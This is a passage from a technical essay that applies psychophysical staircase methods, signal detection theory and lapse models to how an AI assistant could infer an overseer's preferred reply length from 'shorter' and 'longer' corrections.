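Saberi and Green (1996), in *Adaptive psychophysical procedures and imbalance in the psychometric function*, explain where much of this bias comes from. They compare the pull back towards the balance point from equal distances on either side. For a rule that needs k correct answers before a step down, their imbalance ratio at distance d from the balance point x₀ is

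F(x₀ + d)ᵏ / (1 − F(x₀ − d)ᵏ)

The ratio's numerator is the chance of moving down from above the balance point, and its denominator is the chance of moving up from below it. Far above the threshold, the listener always hears the tone, so the numerator approaches 1. Far below it, the listener hears nothing but still guesses right k times in a row with probability 0.5ᵏ, so the denominator approaches 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The ratio therefore approaches 1.33 for k = 2, 1.14 for k = 3 and 1.07 for k = 4. When the ratio exceeds 1, the level comes down from above more readily than it climbs from below, so it spends too much time below the balance point and the average is too low.

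To measure the effect, Saberi and Green simulated 1,000 runs for each combination of rule, step size and run length. One simulated observer had a normal curve and the other a logistic curve, each about 20 decibels wide. Steps ranged from 2 to 20 decibels and runs from 10 to 50 trials, and the threshold estimate was the average of all reversals. With k = 2 and large steps, the estimate fell as much as 8 decibels below the true threshold. With k = 4 or 5, the bias stayed under 2 decibels. Longer runs reduced the scatter of the estimates but barely changed the bias.

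They also calculated the ratio for six plausible curves. The ratios differed considerably, even though most of the curves were so alike that an experimenter could hardly tell them apart from data. An experimenter therefore cannot rely on a measured curve to correct the bias afterwards.

Three listeners then detected tones under two procedures. The conventional one used k = 3 and steps that shrank from 4 to 2 decibels, while the other used k = 4 and constant steps of 5 or 10 decibels. Each listener completed 1,800 trials per condition. The thresholds differed by at most 1.5 decibels, and the standard errors were similar. The listeners generally found the task easier with large steps. These results support the prediction that large steps are acceptable when k is high, but the experiment could not measure bias directly because nobody knows a real listener's true threshold.

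The probability that an overseer says "shorter" rather than "longer" follows a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as length increases. If that curve is symmetric about 200 words, "shorter" is as likely at 240 words as "longer" is at 160, and the same holds at every other distance from 200. With equal steps, the imbalance ratio is then exactly 1 everywhere, so step size causes no lasting bias.

Real curves may be somewhat asymmetric. People might judge length by proportion, so that 160 words seems further from the target than 240 does. Suppose the overseer's curve is logistic in the logarithm of length, with a spread of 0.1, or about 20 words at the target. A staircase with steps of 40 words would then average 201.6 words in the long run. This asymmetry moves the average less than 2 words from the target, while the unequal steps in the earlier example moved it about 16.

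*The Random Step Method for Measuring the Point of Subjective Equality* (2023) provides the most direct test of the equal-step rule on judgments of this kind. A simulated observer compared each of 20 levels with an internal standard at level 13, under three amounts of normally distributed noise. The study ran 10,000 blocks of 100 trials for each method. The one-up, one-down staircase centred on 13 at every noise level. Its estimates of the 50% point varied less than those from levels fixed in advance or from the random step method, which jumps to a random level on the side the last answer indicates. The staircase was worse at measuring the slope, and at high noise some of its runs gave no usable error estimate, but both faults are tolerable for an assistant that only needs the target.

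### Starting level and short runs

Most overseers will not give 100 corrections about length. In shorter runs, the starting level can matter more than the lopsidedness of the curve.

Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, simulated the short tests that researchers give to children. The simulated observer made forced choices, and its chance of being correct at each level followed a fixed curve. Its true threshold was 10 units, and every run started at 30. A step of 1 decibel multiplied or divided the level by 1.122. The table gives the average estimate over 1,000 runs when the observer made no lapses.

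| Procedure | After 10 reversals | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct before a step down, 1 dB steps | 16.8 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| Two correct before a step down, 2 dB steps | 14.2 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| Three correct before a step down, 1 dB steps | 11.5 | 10.3 | 9.3 |

With the most commonly used settings, the estimate after ten reversals was 68% above the threshold. Doubling the step reduced this error because the level came down faster, though it made the short-run estimates slightly more scattered. The stricter rule was more accurate at 20 reversals but needed an average of 146 trials instead of 67. A more gradual curve increased the error, with half the slope raising the average estimate after 20 reversals from 14.1 to 19.3. By 100 reversals, the averages for two of the three procedures had dropped below 10, the direction of the bias that Saberi and Green describe. Running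 more trials reduces the effect of the starting level but does not remove the bias caused by a lopsided curve.

For the 200-word overseer, a staircase that starts far from the target can reverse before it gets there. If it starts at 400 words and moves in steps of 5, the first "longer" comes at 235 words or higher in slightly more than half of runs. The next reply is 5 words longer and will probably draw "shorter" again. That one stray answer then produces two reversals far above the target, and an estimate from the first four or six reversals would include both. With steps of 40 words, the first "longer" comes above 200 words in only about 14% of runs. Starting from below would produce the opposite error, so two assistants with different habitual lengths could reach different conclusions about the same overseer.

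Short runs also make differences between people harder to detect. Witton and colleagues simulated groups whose average thresholds were 5 and 5.5. A standard test would need 38 cases to detect this difference from the true thresholds, but 160 from estimates based on ten reversals. Since the bias depends on the number of reversals, they advise using the same number for every participant. The same advice would apply to an assistant comparing two overseers to see whether they really prefer different lengths.

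Shrinking the steps can solve the problem of starting far from threshold if the steps don't begin to shrink until the level is near threshold. Faes and colleagues simulated staircases of this type on forced-choice tasks in *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* (2007). The staircases converged accurately whatever the spread of the curve, provided that they started clearly above threshold, took a large first step, and used the "accelerated" rule, which shrinks the step only when the answer changes, not after every trial. They also performed better than staircases with a fixed step.

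For the overseer who starts at 400 words, with a first step of 40 words, five consecutive answers of "shorter" bring the reply to 200 words, while the Robbins–Monro rule takes 83 answers. A stray "longer" along the way would shrink the step too early, which is one reason to make the first step large.

### Three ways to read the same answers

The same series of corrections gives different estimates depending on how the assistant reads it. For the twelve-trial run that began at 400 words, the latest level gives 160 words and the reversals give 190. The assistant could also fit a curve to all twelve answers. The overseer said "shorter" to neither of the two 160-word replies, three of the four 200-word replies, and both 240-word replies. A straight line from 0% at 160 words to 75% at 200 crosses 50% at 187 words.

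Oron and Flournoy (2024), in *Up-and-Down*, recommend a refined version of this calculation, centred isotonic regression. It computes the share of positive answers at each level, merges neighbouring levels wherever the share falls when it should rise, and finds where the resulting line crosses the desired percentage. The method assumes only that the true curve never falls. Oron and Flournoy prefer it to averaging, which is biased in several ways, including when the staircase starts far from the target or the target lies near the end of the available range. The second bias could matter for an assistant whose replies have a minimum or maximum length.

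If the assistant knows that the curve is logistic with a spread of 20, the target that makes the twelve answers most likely is about 185 words, with a standard error of about 17. Twelve answers are therefore too few to distinguish the reversal average from either fitted estimate. All three are compatible with 200, but the 160-word reply is not.

The choice of estimator matters more when the steps are unequal. With steps of 20 words up and 10 words down, averaging the lengths gives 216.5 words no matter how long the run is. A fitted curve uses the answer given at each length, so it can still find the 50% point near 200 words, a length the run visits often. An answer about a 214-word reply carries 89% as much information as one about a reply at the target length, so little information is lost. An assistant can therefore shorten its replies in small steps and lengthen them in large ones without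 misjudging the overseer, as long as it keeps the answers and does not mistake its average length for the target. This is a derivation for an overseer whose answers follow a logistic curve, and none of these studies tested it with an AI system.

Fitted curves are also biased. Oron and Flournoy point out that in any adaptive design the number of trials at a level depends on earlier answers. This makes the observed response rates too extreme at levels away from the target, though the effect almost vanishes near it. They therefore advise against using a staircase that aims at the 50% point to estimate, say, the 95% point. An assistant should likewise hesitate to infer from a record of more-or-less corrections which length the overseer would almost always reject.

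### Bayesian staircases

A Bayesian staircase fits the curve during the test and uses the fit to choose the next level. Like Gretta and Price's noisy search, it reweights every possible target after each answer, but its weights are probabilities. It multiplies each weight by the chance that an overseer with that target would have given the answer, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Some versions place the next trial at the current best estimate, while others, such as the Psi method, choose the level with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

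Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, tested five such methods on simulated depth perception with 60 to 120 trials. When the observer's performance rose steadily with the level, all five had a median bias below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for levels fixed in advance. The best versions aimed to reduce only uncertainty about the threshold, and with 60 trials they were about as precise as the ordinary Psi method with 120. The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods, because each used the same family of curves that generated the answers.

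The results changed completely when performance rose and then fell again, as it does when the two eyes' images differ too much to produce an impression of depth. Methods that assumed a steady rise had a median bias of more than 4,000%. Versions that allowed for the fall kept it below 5%, and with 120 trials, allowing for the fall did not make the two best methods any worse when the curve did rise steadily. The overseer who takes a 1,500-word reply for a report and asks for more also has a curve that reverses. An assistant could allow for the reversal in its model, or keep its trial lengths within a range where the overseer is judging the same sort of text.

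A Bayesian method also needs an assumption about how steep the curve is. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues, in *What slope should be assumed for the psychometric function?*, note that experimenters often fix this value instead of estimating it for each person, although the bias and precision of the result depend on it. Across 71 participants, they measured an average slope of 1. Chopin and colleagues nevertheless gave one of their methods a slope of 2, because assuming a curve steeper than the real one reduces the bias.

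The target estimated from the twelve answers about reply length is similarly sensitive to the assumed spread. With equal starting probabilities for all targets, the most probable target is 190 words if the assistant assumes a spread of 10, 185 if it assumes 20, and 175 if it assumes 40. A larger assumed spread makes the early answers of "shorter", at 280 words and above, less certain in advance, so they count as evidence for a lower target. They have little effect when the assumed spread is small and the curve is steeper.

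Oron and Flournoy also object to methods that keep placing trials at their current best estimate, because these tend to settle early on one level and correct slowly if the first few answers were misleading. In simulated drug trials, each patient had one tolerance threshold and gave one answer. The trials aimed to find the dose that harms 30% of patients. Over 500 different curves, with 30 patients each, an up-down rule found an acceptable dose about as often as the best competing methods and was less sensitive to the starting dose. The competing methods gave 10–25% more patients an acceptable dose on average, but this number varied about twice as much from trial to trial. In the hardest setting, the most common result for one of them was that no patient got an acceptable dose. An assistant that settled on a length in the same way might please one overseer immediately and annoy another for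 the whole series.

In *A comparison of fixed-step-size and Bayesian staircases for sensory threshold estimation* (2007), Alcalá-Quintana and García-Pérez optimised a Bayesian staircase and four fixed-step staircases for a task with two alternatives, then tested them on simulated and real observers. In the simulations, both kinds gave dependable average estimates after enough trials, and the Bayesian estimates always varied less. With real observers, the two kinds were equally efficient, but neither converged on a stable value, and the scatter did not shrink with additional trials as it had in the simulations. They recommended a fixed-step staircase that steps down after three correct answers and runs for 18 to 30 reversals.

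That experiment is a reason not to read too much into differences of 5% or 10% between simulated methods. A simulated observer keeps the same curve throughout, so more answers must narrow the estimate. If a person's cut-off between the two answers shifts during the session, additional answers partly measure the shift.

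## Laboratory experiments on response criteria

The position of a real person's psychometric function depends partly on how they choose to answer when unsure, and experimenters have measured how far that choice can move the threshold.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Suppose a listener's impression of loudness varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. It averages 0 when there is silence and x when there is a tone of level x. The listener says "yes" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off, the response criterion. A "yes" to a tone is a hit, and a "yes" to silence is a false alarm. The theory measures sensitivity by

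d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is 1.

Suppose two listeners hear equally well, but one has a criterion of 1 and the other, more cautious, has a criterion of 2. For a tone of level 2, the first has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the second has 50% hits and 2% false alarms, so d′ is 2 for both. But a simple staircase that plays a tone on every trial settles at the level where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which is where the average impression equals the criterion. It gives the first listener a threshold of 1 and the second a threshold of 2. Without silent trials there are no false alarms to count, so the staircase can't distinguish the second listener's caution from poorer hearing.

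The staircase would find the same level whether instructions, rewards or habit had set the criterion. Similarly, a staircase run on "shorter" and "longer" finds the length at which the overseer switches from one answer to the other, which may not be the length the overseer wants.

### Hits and accuracy

Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, measured how much the criterion matters in an ordinary detection task. Their 69 participants looked for faint grey circles in a checkerboard that appeared for a twentieth of a second. Each participant completed 200 trials with each of four methods of finding a threshold. The two classic methods were a staircase that applied Levitt's two-in-a-row rule to hits and a fixed set of seven contrasts. The other two were versions of these in which half the trials contained no circles.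 The new staircase worked in blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five without, and adjusted the contrast according to accuracy, defined as the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers.

All four methods aimed at 70%. The participants then took a 100-trial test at each estimated threshold, with circles in half the trials.

| Method | Hits in the test | False alarms | Accuracy |
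|---|---|---|---|
| Classic staircase | 77% | 8% | 84% |
| Classic fixed contrasts | 81% | 11% | 85% |
| Fixed contrasts with empty trials | 78% | 12% | 84% |
| Staircase with empty trials | 52% | 11% | 71% |

Tarasi and colleagues conclude that the classic methods overestimate thresholds because participants were reluctant to say "yes". But the classic staircase was designed to produce about 70% hits, and the new one 70% accuracy. A person with 70% hits and 8% false alarms is right on 70% of the trials with circles and 92% of those without, an accuracy of 81%. Accuracy with the classic staircase was 14 percentage points above 70%, and 11 of those points would have appeared even if the hit rate had been exactly 70%. The other three arose because the hit rate in the test was 77%.

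A control experiment with 25 other people fits this calculation. It used the new staircase's blocks and adjustment rules but counted only hits. Its thresholds gave 79.5% accuracy, which is what 70% hits and 11% false alarms would produce. The method that used fixed contrasts with empty trials did no better than the classic methods because its fitted curve treated the empty trials as one more contrast level. Empty trials therefore help only if the procedure uses the false alarms to set the threshold.

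The difference in goals explains the average result better than it explains individual results. Nearly half the participants scored at least 90% at the classic staircase's threshold, which requires a hit rate of at least 80%. So for many people the classic staircase also missed its own goal, perhaps partly because it based the threshold on only the last three trials.

Tracking accuracy does not completely remove the effect of the criterion either. A person with 70% hits and 30% false alarms is 70% accurate with a d′ of 1.05, while a cautious person with 45% hits and 5% false alarms needs a d′ of 1.52 to be equally accurate. The cautious person would therefore still get a somewhat higher threshold. The supporting simulation could not show this because its observers differed in criterion but were all equally accurate at the target level.

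Tarasi and colleagues expect criteria to matter less when people choose between two directions, such as leftward and rightward motion, because both alternatives really occur. An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt this. If they are right, criteria should also matter less when people correct an assistant with "shorter" or "longer", which are directions too.

### Moving the midpoint on request

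In *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity* (2011), Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues showed three observers a row of three blurred patches for a fifth of a second. In one task, the observers said whether the middle patch was above or below the line through the outer two. In the other, two of the observers said whether it was left or right of the midpoint. After ordinary sessions, the observers received a new instruction to answer correctly when the direction was clear, but always press the same button when unsure.

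Every curve moved sideways, and no slope changed significantly. In the left-or-right task, one observer's 50% point moved by 2.2% of the distance between patches, about 0.8 of the curve's standard deviation. A shift of 0.8 standard deviations would move the 200-word overseer's 50% point by about 28 words. In the up-or-down task, the same observer had a natural bias of 0.7%, and the deliberate bias in the opposite direction brought the 50% point almost to zero, so anyone who saw only the two curves would have taken the feigned answers for the unbiased ones.

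In a second experiment, a small square after each answer showed the observers whether they were right by a standard the experimenters had displaced by 1.75%. The observers knew that the standard was arbitrary and that they had to learn it. In all five comparisons, the 50% point came within 0.3 percentage points of the new standard, and the slope changed significantly in only one.

Two of the three observers co-wrote the paper, and Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the slope stays exactly the same. But they needed only to show that large shifts are possible without an obvious loss of precision. They had thought an artificial criterion might be harder to hold steady, which would have flattened the curve and revealed the bias.

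They explain the result with a simple model. The observer presses the favoured button whenever the internal signal is within c of zero, and otherwise answers according to its sign. The favoured answer then occurs whenever the signal plus noise exceeds −c, which shifts the original curve sideways by c. If the 200-word overseer said "longer" whenever a reply seemed within 30 words of the right length, the 50% point would move to 230 words. The answers would be as consistent as before, so the habit would not show in the slope of the curve or the scatter of the staircase.

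### Three judgments behind two answers

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana build on such results in their indecision model, which has two boundaries. Impressions below the lower boundary seem too short, those above the upper one seem too long, and those in between, in the indecision zone, are undecided. If the task allows only two answers, the person has to report undecided cases as one or the other. The conventional account has a single cut-off that divides all impressions into two kinds, so nobody could be undecided, and an instruction about what to do when unsure would have no effect. It also implies that people could never report that two things seem the same, which they readily do if the experimenter lets them.

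For an overseer with boundaries at 170 and 230 words and a spread of 20, a 200-word reply seems too long 18% of the time, too short 18% and about right 64%. The table shows what the assistant would find depending on how the overseer answers when undecided. The last column gives the Fisher information of one answer at the length in the second column, relative to an answer from an overseer with no indecision zone.

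| Answer when undecided | Length at which "shorter" and "longer" are equally likely | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always "longer" | 230 | 100% |
| Always "shorter" | 170 | 100% |
| Either, at random | 200 | 36% |
| "About right" | 200 | 98% |

These figures come from the model. Random guessing keeps the midpoint in the centre but flattens the curve, so the assistant needs nearly three times as many answers. People told to guess evenly may not manage it, since they do not keep count of their guesses.

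The zone can also be off-centre. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana suggest that an observer may watch closely for departures in one direction and notice the other only when it is conspicuous. An overseer whose job is to keep replies short might, on reflection, choose 200 words, yet object to anything over 210 and accept replies as short as 150. The centre of that zone is 180 words.

This is why they claim that a shifted 50% point need not mean that perception has shifted. If people judge whether a mark is left or right of a line's midpoint, and their 50% point lies to the left of the true midpoint, the cause may be a distortion of perceived space, an off-centre zone, or a habit of answering "right" when unsure. With one stimulus per trial, even allowing an "undecided" answer cannot separate the first two, because moving all the impressions one way affects the answers in the same way as moving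 both boundaries of the zone the other way. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) reaches the same conclusion using signal detection theory, which can locate the criterion and the impressions only relative to each other.

Morgan and colleagues' data cannot show that the undecided zone exists, because a single cut-off that observers shift when asked would produce the same curves. Better evidence comes from people who did several tasks with the same stimuli. In a study of clicks and flashes, one observer most often called the two simultaneous when they really were. But when the same observer had to say which came first, the answers split evenly when the click came noticeably later than the flash, which implied that the two seemed simultaneous at that delay. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana fitted both results with a model in which the observer perceived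 the stimuli identically in both tasks, but used different boundaries in each and answered "flash first" in 20% of the undecided cases. By analogy, an assistant could infer different targets from the same overseer depending on whether it asks "too long or too short?" or "is this about right?"

How observers answer when undecided can have a large effect on a staircase. In *The interpretation of psychometric functions*, García Pérez and Alcalá Quintana ran staircases for observers who judged which of two lines was longer. One observer's threshold was 830 pixels when all the undecided answers favoured one side, 848 when they were split evenly, and 870 when they all favoured the other side. Another observer's thresholds in the same three conditions were 879, 844 and 835 pixels. Order effects in comparing two stimuli also contribute to these differences.

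### An overseer who says nothing

Laboratory observers have to answer on every trial, but an overseer can say nothing. Suppose an overseer judges length perfectly and asks for a change only when a reply is more than 30 words above or below 200. An assistant that starts at 400 words and changes the length by 20 words after each request gets nine requests for "shorter", then silence at 220. If it starts at 100 words, it gets four requests for "longer", then silence at 180. The replies end up 40 words apart with the same overseer.

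Smaller steps make the difference larger. With steps of 5 words, the assistant would stop at the edges of the zone, at 230 words when coming from above and 170 when coming from below. Larger steps carry it further inside the zone. The friction test for explosives has the same weakness.

If the overseer's judgments are noisy, the assistant can keep learning after a silence. With boundaries at 170 and 230 words and a spread of 20, a 220-word reply draws "shorter" 38% of the time and "longer" 8%. An assistant that keeps its length after silence but still responds to later corrections therefore drifts towards the centre. In the long run, 48% of its replies have 200 words, 23% have 180 and 23% have 220. The standard deviation is 17 words, compared with 22 when the overseer has no zone of silence and answers every time. Keeping the same length after silence is thus a reasonable rule, as long as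 the overseer judges each reply afresh. Learning suffers when the assistant takes the first silence as final approval, or when the overseer stops paying attention to length.

Silence can mean several things that the assistant would want to treat differently. If the overseer likes 180, 200 and 220 words equally, stopping at any of them does no harm. But the overseer may know that 220 words is too long and find a correction more trouble than reading 20 extra words. That is sensible for one reply, but over a hundred replies it adds up to 2,000 unwanted words. The overseer may also have given up on corrections that seemed to have no effect, or may not have read the reply. In those cases the silence carries no information about length, and an assistant that treated fifty such silences as evidence for 220 words would become confident for no reason.

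### Starting from both sides

An assistant could approach the target once from 400 words and once from 100, then average the two stopping points. For the overseer above, that gives exactly 200. With other starting lengths, steps of 20 could make the answer wrong by up to 10 words, because each run may stop anywhere in the outermost 20 words of the zone. A bigger problem is that this method estimates the centre of the zone, which may not be the length the overseer prefers. If the overseer prefers 200 words but tolerates anything from 190 to 250, the runs stop at 240 and 200, and the average is 220.

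Using both sides may also help keep the criterion from moving. Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment by Lages and Treisman in which people compared striped patterns with one they had memorised. When the test patterns clustered above or below the memorised one, the 50% point moved towards the middle of the tested range. By analogy, an overseer may find a 240-word reply short after reading ten replies of 300 to 400 words, but long after reading ten very short ones.

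Interleaving the two series, as Cornsweet proposed, makes it harder for the overseer to answer out of habit or to follow the direction of the series. In the noiseless example, the two series would settle at 220 and 180 words. The assistant can infer from this gap that the overseer has a zone at least 40 words wide. But interleaving does not expose a constant way of answering when unsure. If the overseer always said "longer" in undecided cases, both series would meet at 230 words and stay together. Morgan and colleagues' observers saw the displacements in random order, with no series to follow, and still shifted their curves.

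Changing the question works better against this habit. The assistant could sometimes ask "Is this too long?" and sometimes "Is this too short?" An overseer who says "yes" only when sure would have a 50% point of 230 words for the first question and 170 for the second. The two results mark the edges of the zone, so neither edge is mistaken for the target. This is an inference from the indecision model and would need testing. Participants leaned towards "no" in all four of Tarasi and colleagues' tests, so a single yes/no question would probably give a biased answer.

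### Letting the overseer say "about right"

People don't have to guess if they can give a third answer. Fechner first forced people to choose, then discarded all those experiments and let people say they were undecided. He later counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana criticise because it flattens the curve just as even guessing does. An assistant should therefore record "about right" as a separate answer.

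The simplest way to handle "I don't know" in a staircase is to move the level by the average change a guess would have produced. With Kaernbach's weighted rule, a guess between two alternatives lowers the level by one step half the time and raises it by three steps the other half, so "I don't know" should raise it by one. With equal steps up and down, the average is zero and the level does not change. Kaernbach (2009), in *Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, recommends an "unforced" version of the weighted rule that accepts "I don't know". He reports that the extra answer left the results valid, made the procedure more efficient and was more comfortable, at least for inexperienced participants.

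Those tasks had a known right answer, so the finding does not transfer directly to corrections. But the gain in efficiency agrees with the calculation for the 200-word overseer, where replacing random guesses with "about right" raises the information per answer from 36% to 98%. Unlike silence, "about right" also shows that the overseer has considered the length, although a hurried overseer could press the button for every reply. If the zone is not centred on the preferred length, the assistant still finds the centre of the zone instead of that length.

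More finely graded answers, such as "slightly shorter" and "much shorter", seem to offer even more information. But *On the limitations of fixed-step-size adaptive methods with response confidence* (Hsu and Chin) simulates staircases with graded confidence and concludes that such extensions are "somewhat restricted". One difficulty for corrections is that an overseer may say "much" more readily in one direction than the other. Suppose the assistant moves 10 words for "slightly" and 40 for "much", and the overseer says "much shorter" in half of the requests for shorter text but never says "much longer". The average step is then 25 words down and 10 up, and the staircase balances at about 182 words, 18 fewer than if the overseer used "much" equally in both directions. An assistant that used the graded answers to fit a curve, with separate boundaries for each grade, would not have to assume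 that "much" means the same in both directions.

### Catch trials without a right answer

Tarasi and colleagues' method depends on trials in which "yes" is certainly wrong. Corrections offer no such trials, because they are what Sperling calls Type 2 answers, which have no objectively right or wrong response. An absurdly long reply would show whether the overseer was paying attention, but it would reveal little about their criterion, because nearly everyone would call it too long.

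An assistant's developers could create a right answer by assigning a target, such as asking overseers to correct replies as if a client wanted exactly 200 words. If someone answered "longer" and "shorter" equally often at 215 words, the developers would know that this person tends to answer "longer" too often at 200. They would have to withhold feedback, since Morgan and colleagues' observers shifted their criteria to match the feedback they received.

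It is less clear whether to correct for the 15-word offset. Suppose the same person's own corrections later balanced at 300 words. Subtracting 15 would be right if the offset came from a habit of saying "longer" when unsure, but wrong if the person misjudges word counts and likes replies that look the way 300-word replies do.

### When the criterion is the target

For an assistant, unlike a perception researcher, the criterion may be worth learning. Someone who reads on a phone may object quickly to long replies and hardly ever to short ones because long replies cause them more trouble. This criterion is what the assistant should learn, and a procedure that removed it would give the reader longer replies than they want. The objection that a 50% point mixes perception with decision is therefore much weaker here. If the overseer is content with 180-word replies, it does not matter whether the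 replies look longer than they are or the overseer dislikes reading.

This reply holds only if the criterion reflects what the overseer wants from the assistant, rather than a habit in undecided cases, the lengths of recent replies, the effort of typing a correction, or feedback that rewarded someone else's standard. An assistant's developers can test for these influences by changing something that should not matter, such as the starting length or the wording of the question. If the 50% point stays at 180 words, they have some reason to treat it as the target. If it moves from 170 to 230 when only the wording changes, the overseer has a range of acceptable lengths rather than a single target.

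According to signal detection theory, people should move their criteria when one kind of mistake becomes more harmful or one kind of case more common. Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, report that people on average move them too little, even when they know the advantage of moving them. Some people shift well and others not at all. If overseers are similar, two people who suffer equally from long replies could end up with replies of different lengths because only one of them responds by correcting the length.

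## Lapses, random answers and a moving target

A lapse is an answer that has nothing to do with the length of the text, unlike an answer based on a skewed criterion. It happens when the overseer is on the phone, for example, or clicks the wrong button. Overseers also change their minds, so the target can move while the assistant is still looking for it. Psychophysicists have studied both problems, mostly with simulated observers. The figures below for the 200-word overseer are derived by extending their models to corrections.

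### Adding lapses to the curve

Let λ be the lapse rate, the share of answers that are lapses, and let g be the share of lapses that come out as "shorter". The chance of "shorter" at x words is then

P(x) = (1 − λ)F(x) + λg

Suppose 10% of answers are coin flips, so that λ is 0.10 and g is 0.5. The curve now runs from 0.05 to 0.95 instead of from 0 to 1. At 200 words the chance of "shorter" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05, which is still 0.50, so the 50% point doesn't move. The slope there falls by a tenth, which reduces the information in each answer to 0.9², or 81%, of what it was. The standard error after 100 answers grows by about 11%, from 4.0 words to 4.4. The assistant can make up the loss with 23% more answers.

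The result is worse if the lapses all go one way, perhaps because the "shorter" button is nearer the overseer's thumb. With g = 1 and 10% lapses, the answers balance where 0.9F + 0.1 = 0.5, so F is 0.444 and the balance point is about 195.5 words. Collecting more answers does not correct this shift. With 20% lapses, the staircase would balance at 190 words. With 50%, there would be no balance point, and the replies would keep shrinking.

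One-sided lapses and a shifted criterion look the same near the target but different far from it. If a 50-word reply is far too short, an overseer who favours "shorter" only when unsure will almost never give that answer, but one who lapses towards "shorter" on 10% of trials will give it roughly one time in ten.

In forced-choice tasks, even coin-flip answers bias the estimated threshold, because a lapse can only make the observer look less able. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) simulated an observer who judged which of two dot patterns moved faster and answered at random on 0% to 40% of trials. The estimated thresholds rose with the lapse rate under every procedure, by an amount that depended on how the researchers calculated them. With no lapses, the average of a staircase's reversals was 0.06 degrees per second higher than the threshold from a curve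 fitted to the same trials. At a lapse rate of 40%, it was 0.56 higher, on a true threshold of 0.97. For QUEST, a Bayesian staircase, the gap between its most probable threshold and the fitted one grew from 0.19 to 2.57. Advice from forced-choice studies about how much lapsing a test can tolerate is therefore too pessimistic for "shorter" and "longer" corrections when the lapses are coin flips, and broadly right when they favour one side.

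### How long a wrong answer lasts

The effect of a lapse on a fixed-step staircase soon fades. With steps of 20 words, a wrong answer leaves the next reply 40 words from where the right answer would have put it. Near the target, each later answer roughly halves that difference on average, so about 5 words remain after three answers. With steps of 5 words, the initial difference is only 10 words, but it takes about five answers to halve. During the descent from 400 words, a lapse adds two corrections, one to undo the wrong step and one to make the missed step.

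When steps shrink after every answer, an early lapse takes many more corrections to undo. With steps of 40/n words, a mistaken "longer" at the first reply raises the level to 440 and lengthens the descent from 83 corrections to 616, because the largest step went in the wrong direction.

Bisection never recovers from a lapse, though the size of the error depends on when the lapse comes. Suppose an overseer wants 200 words and judges length perfectly apart from lapses, and an assistant bisects between 0 and 1,024 words. If the overseer mistakenly answers "longer" to the first question, at 512 words, the assistant ends up at 512. If the overseer makes the same mistake at the sixth question, at 208 words, the assistant ends up only 8 words from the target.

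The same weakness affects any learner that permanently discards every target inconsistent with an answer, such as a cutting-plane learner, which slices away part of the space of possible targets after each correction. If a fraction λ of answers are wrong, independently of one another, the true target survives k corrections with probability

(1 − λ)^k

If 2% of corrections are wrong, the chance that every correction so far has been right is 0.98^55, or about one third, after 55 corrections, and 13% after 100. A careful overseer could easily be wrong that often, since lapsing on 4% of answers and choosing at random between "more" and "less" would make 2% of them wrong. If a learner never reconsiders what it has ruled out, each further correction makes it more likely to have discarded the right answer.

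If the rule is changed so that the learner discards a target only after four contradictions, the true target survives 55 corrections with a probability of about 98%. The search is slower, because wrong targets also survive longer. Bayesian methods and Gretta and Price's noisy search provide the same protection more gradually by weighting the candidates.

### Fitting a curve that has no room for lapses

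A lapse can still mislead a Bayesian or maximum-likelihood learner if its model assumes that lapses never happen. In the twelve-answer run above, the most likely target is about 185 words when the spread is 20. Suppose the assistant then sends a 20-word reply, and the overseer, who isn't looking, says "shorter". If the target were 185 and lapses were impossible, the chance of that answer would be about 1 in 3,800. A lower target makes the answer less improbable, so the most likely target drops to 169 words. If the model instead allows for 10% of answers to be coin flips, the chance of that answer is about 5% wherever the target is, so it carries almost no information and the estimate stays at 185.

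Wichmann and Hill (2001) give a similar example from a forced-choice detection task with six blocks of 50 trials. The observer has a perfect score at the strongest signal until the last trial, when they blink, miss the signal and guess wrong. Without that trial, the fitted slope is 1.045. Including it lowers the slope to 0.560 if the fit assumes no lapses, but changes it only to 1.062 if the fit can also adjust the lapse rate.

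To find out how serious the problem is in ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 data sets. They varied the lapse rate from 0% to 5%, the number of trials from 120 to 960, and the placement of the six signal levels. When the fit assumed no lapses, the estimated threshold was off by up to about 8% of the range of levels, and the estimated slope was up to 30% too shallow. The bias was greatest when some signals were so strong that the observer should have been right nearly every time.

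More trials did not reduce this bias but made the estimates look more precise. With 960 trials, the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval. An assistant that learned from a long record of corrections without allowing for lapses would likewise become more certain of its estimate without reducing the bias.

Wichmann and Hill's remedy was to estimate the lapse rate as part of the fit, limiting it to between 0 and 6%. They reported that this left the other estimates essentially unbiased with 480 trials or more. Setting the lapse rate in advance worked only if the guess was within about one percentage point of the true rate, but one of them found that the fitted rate for a single observer ranged from 0 to 5% across experiments. They also warned that the fitted rate is a poor measure of how often someone lapses, because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials stand out from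 ordinary mistakes. For observers who do lapse on more than 6% of trials, they suggest encouragement or, if that fails, replacement, but an assistant is hardly in a position to recommend replacing its overseer.

For directional corrections, the threshold bias should be smaller if the assistant has tried equally extreme lengths on both sides of the target, because random answers during lapses pull the estimate in opposite directions on the two sides. A staircase that starts at 400 words lacks this balance. The replies that are easy to judge are all too long, so the lapses that affect the estimate most are mistaken requests for "longer", which pull it up. This is an inference from the shape of the curve, and it is another reason to start some series from below the target.

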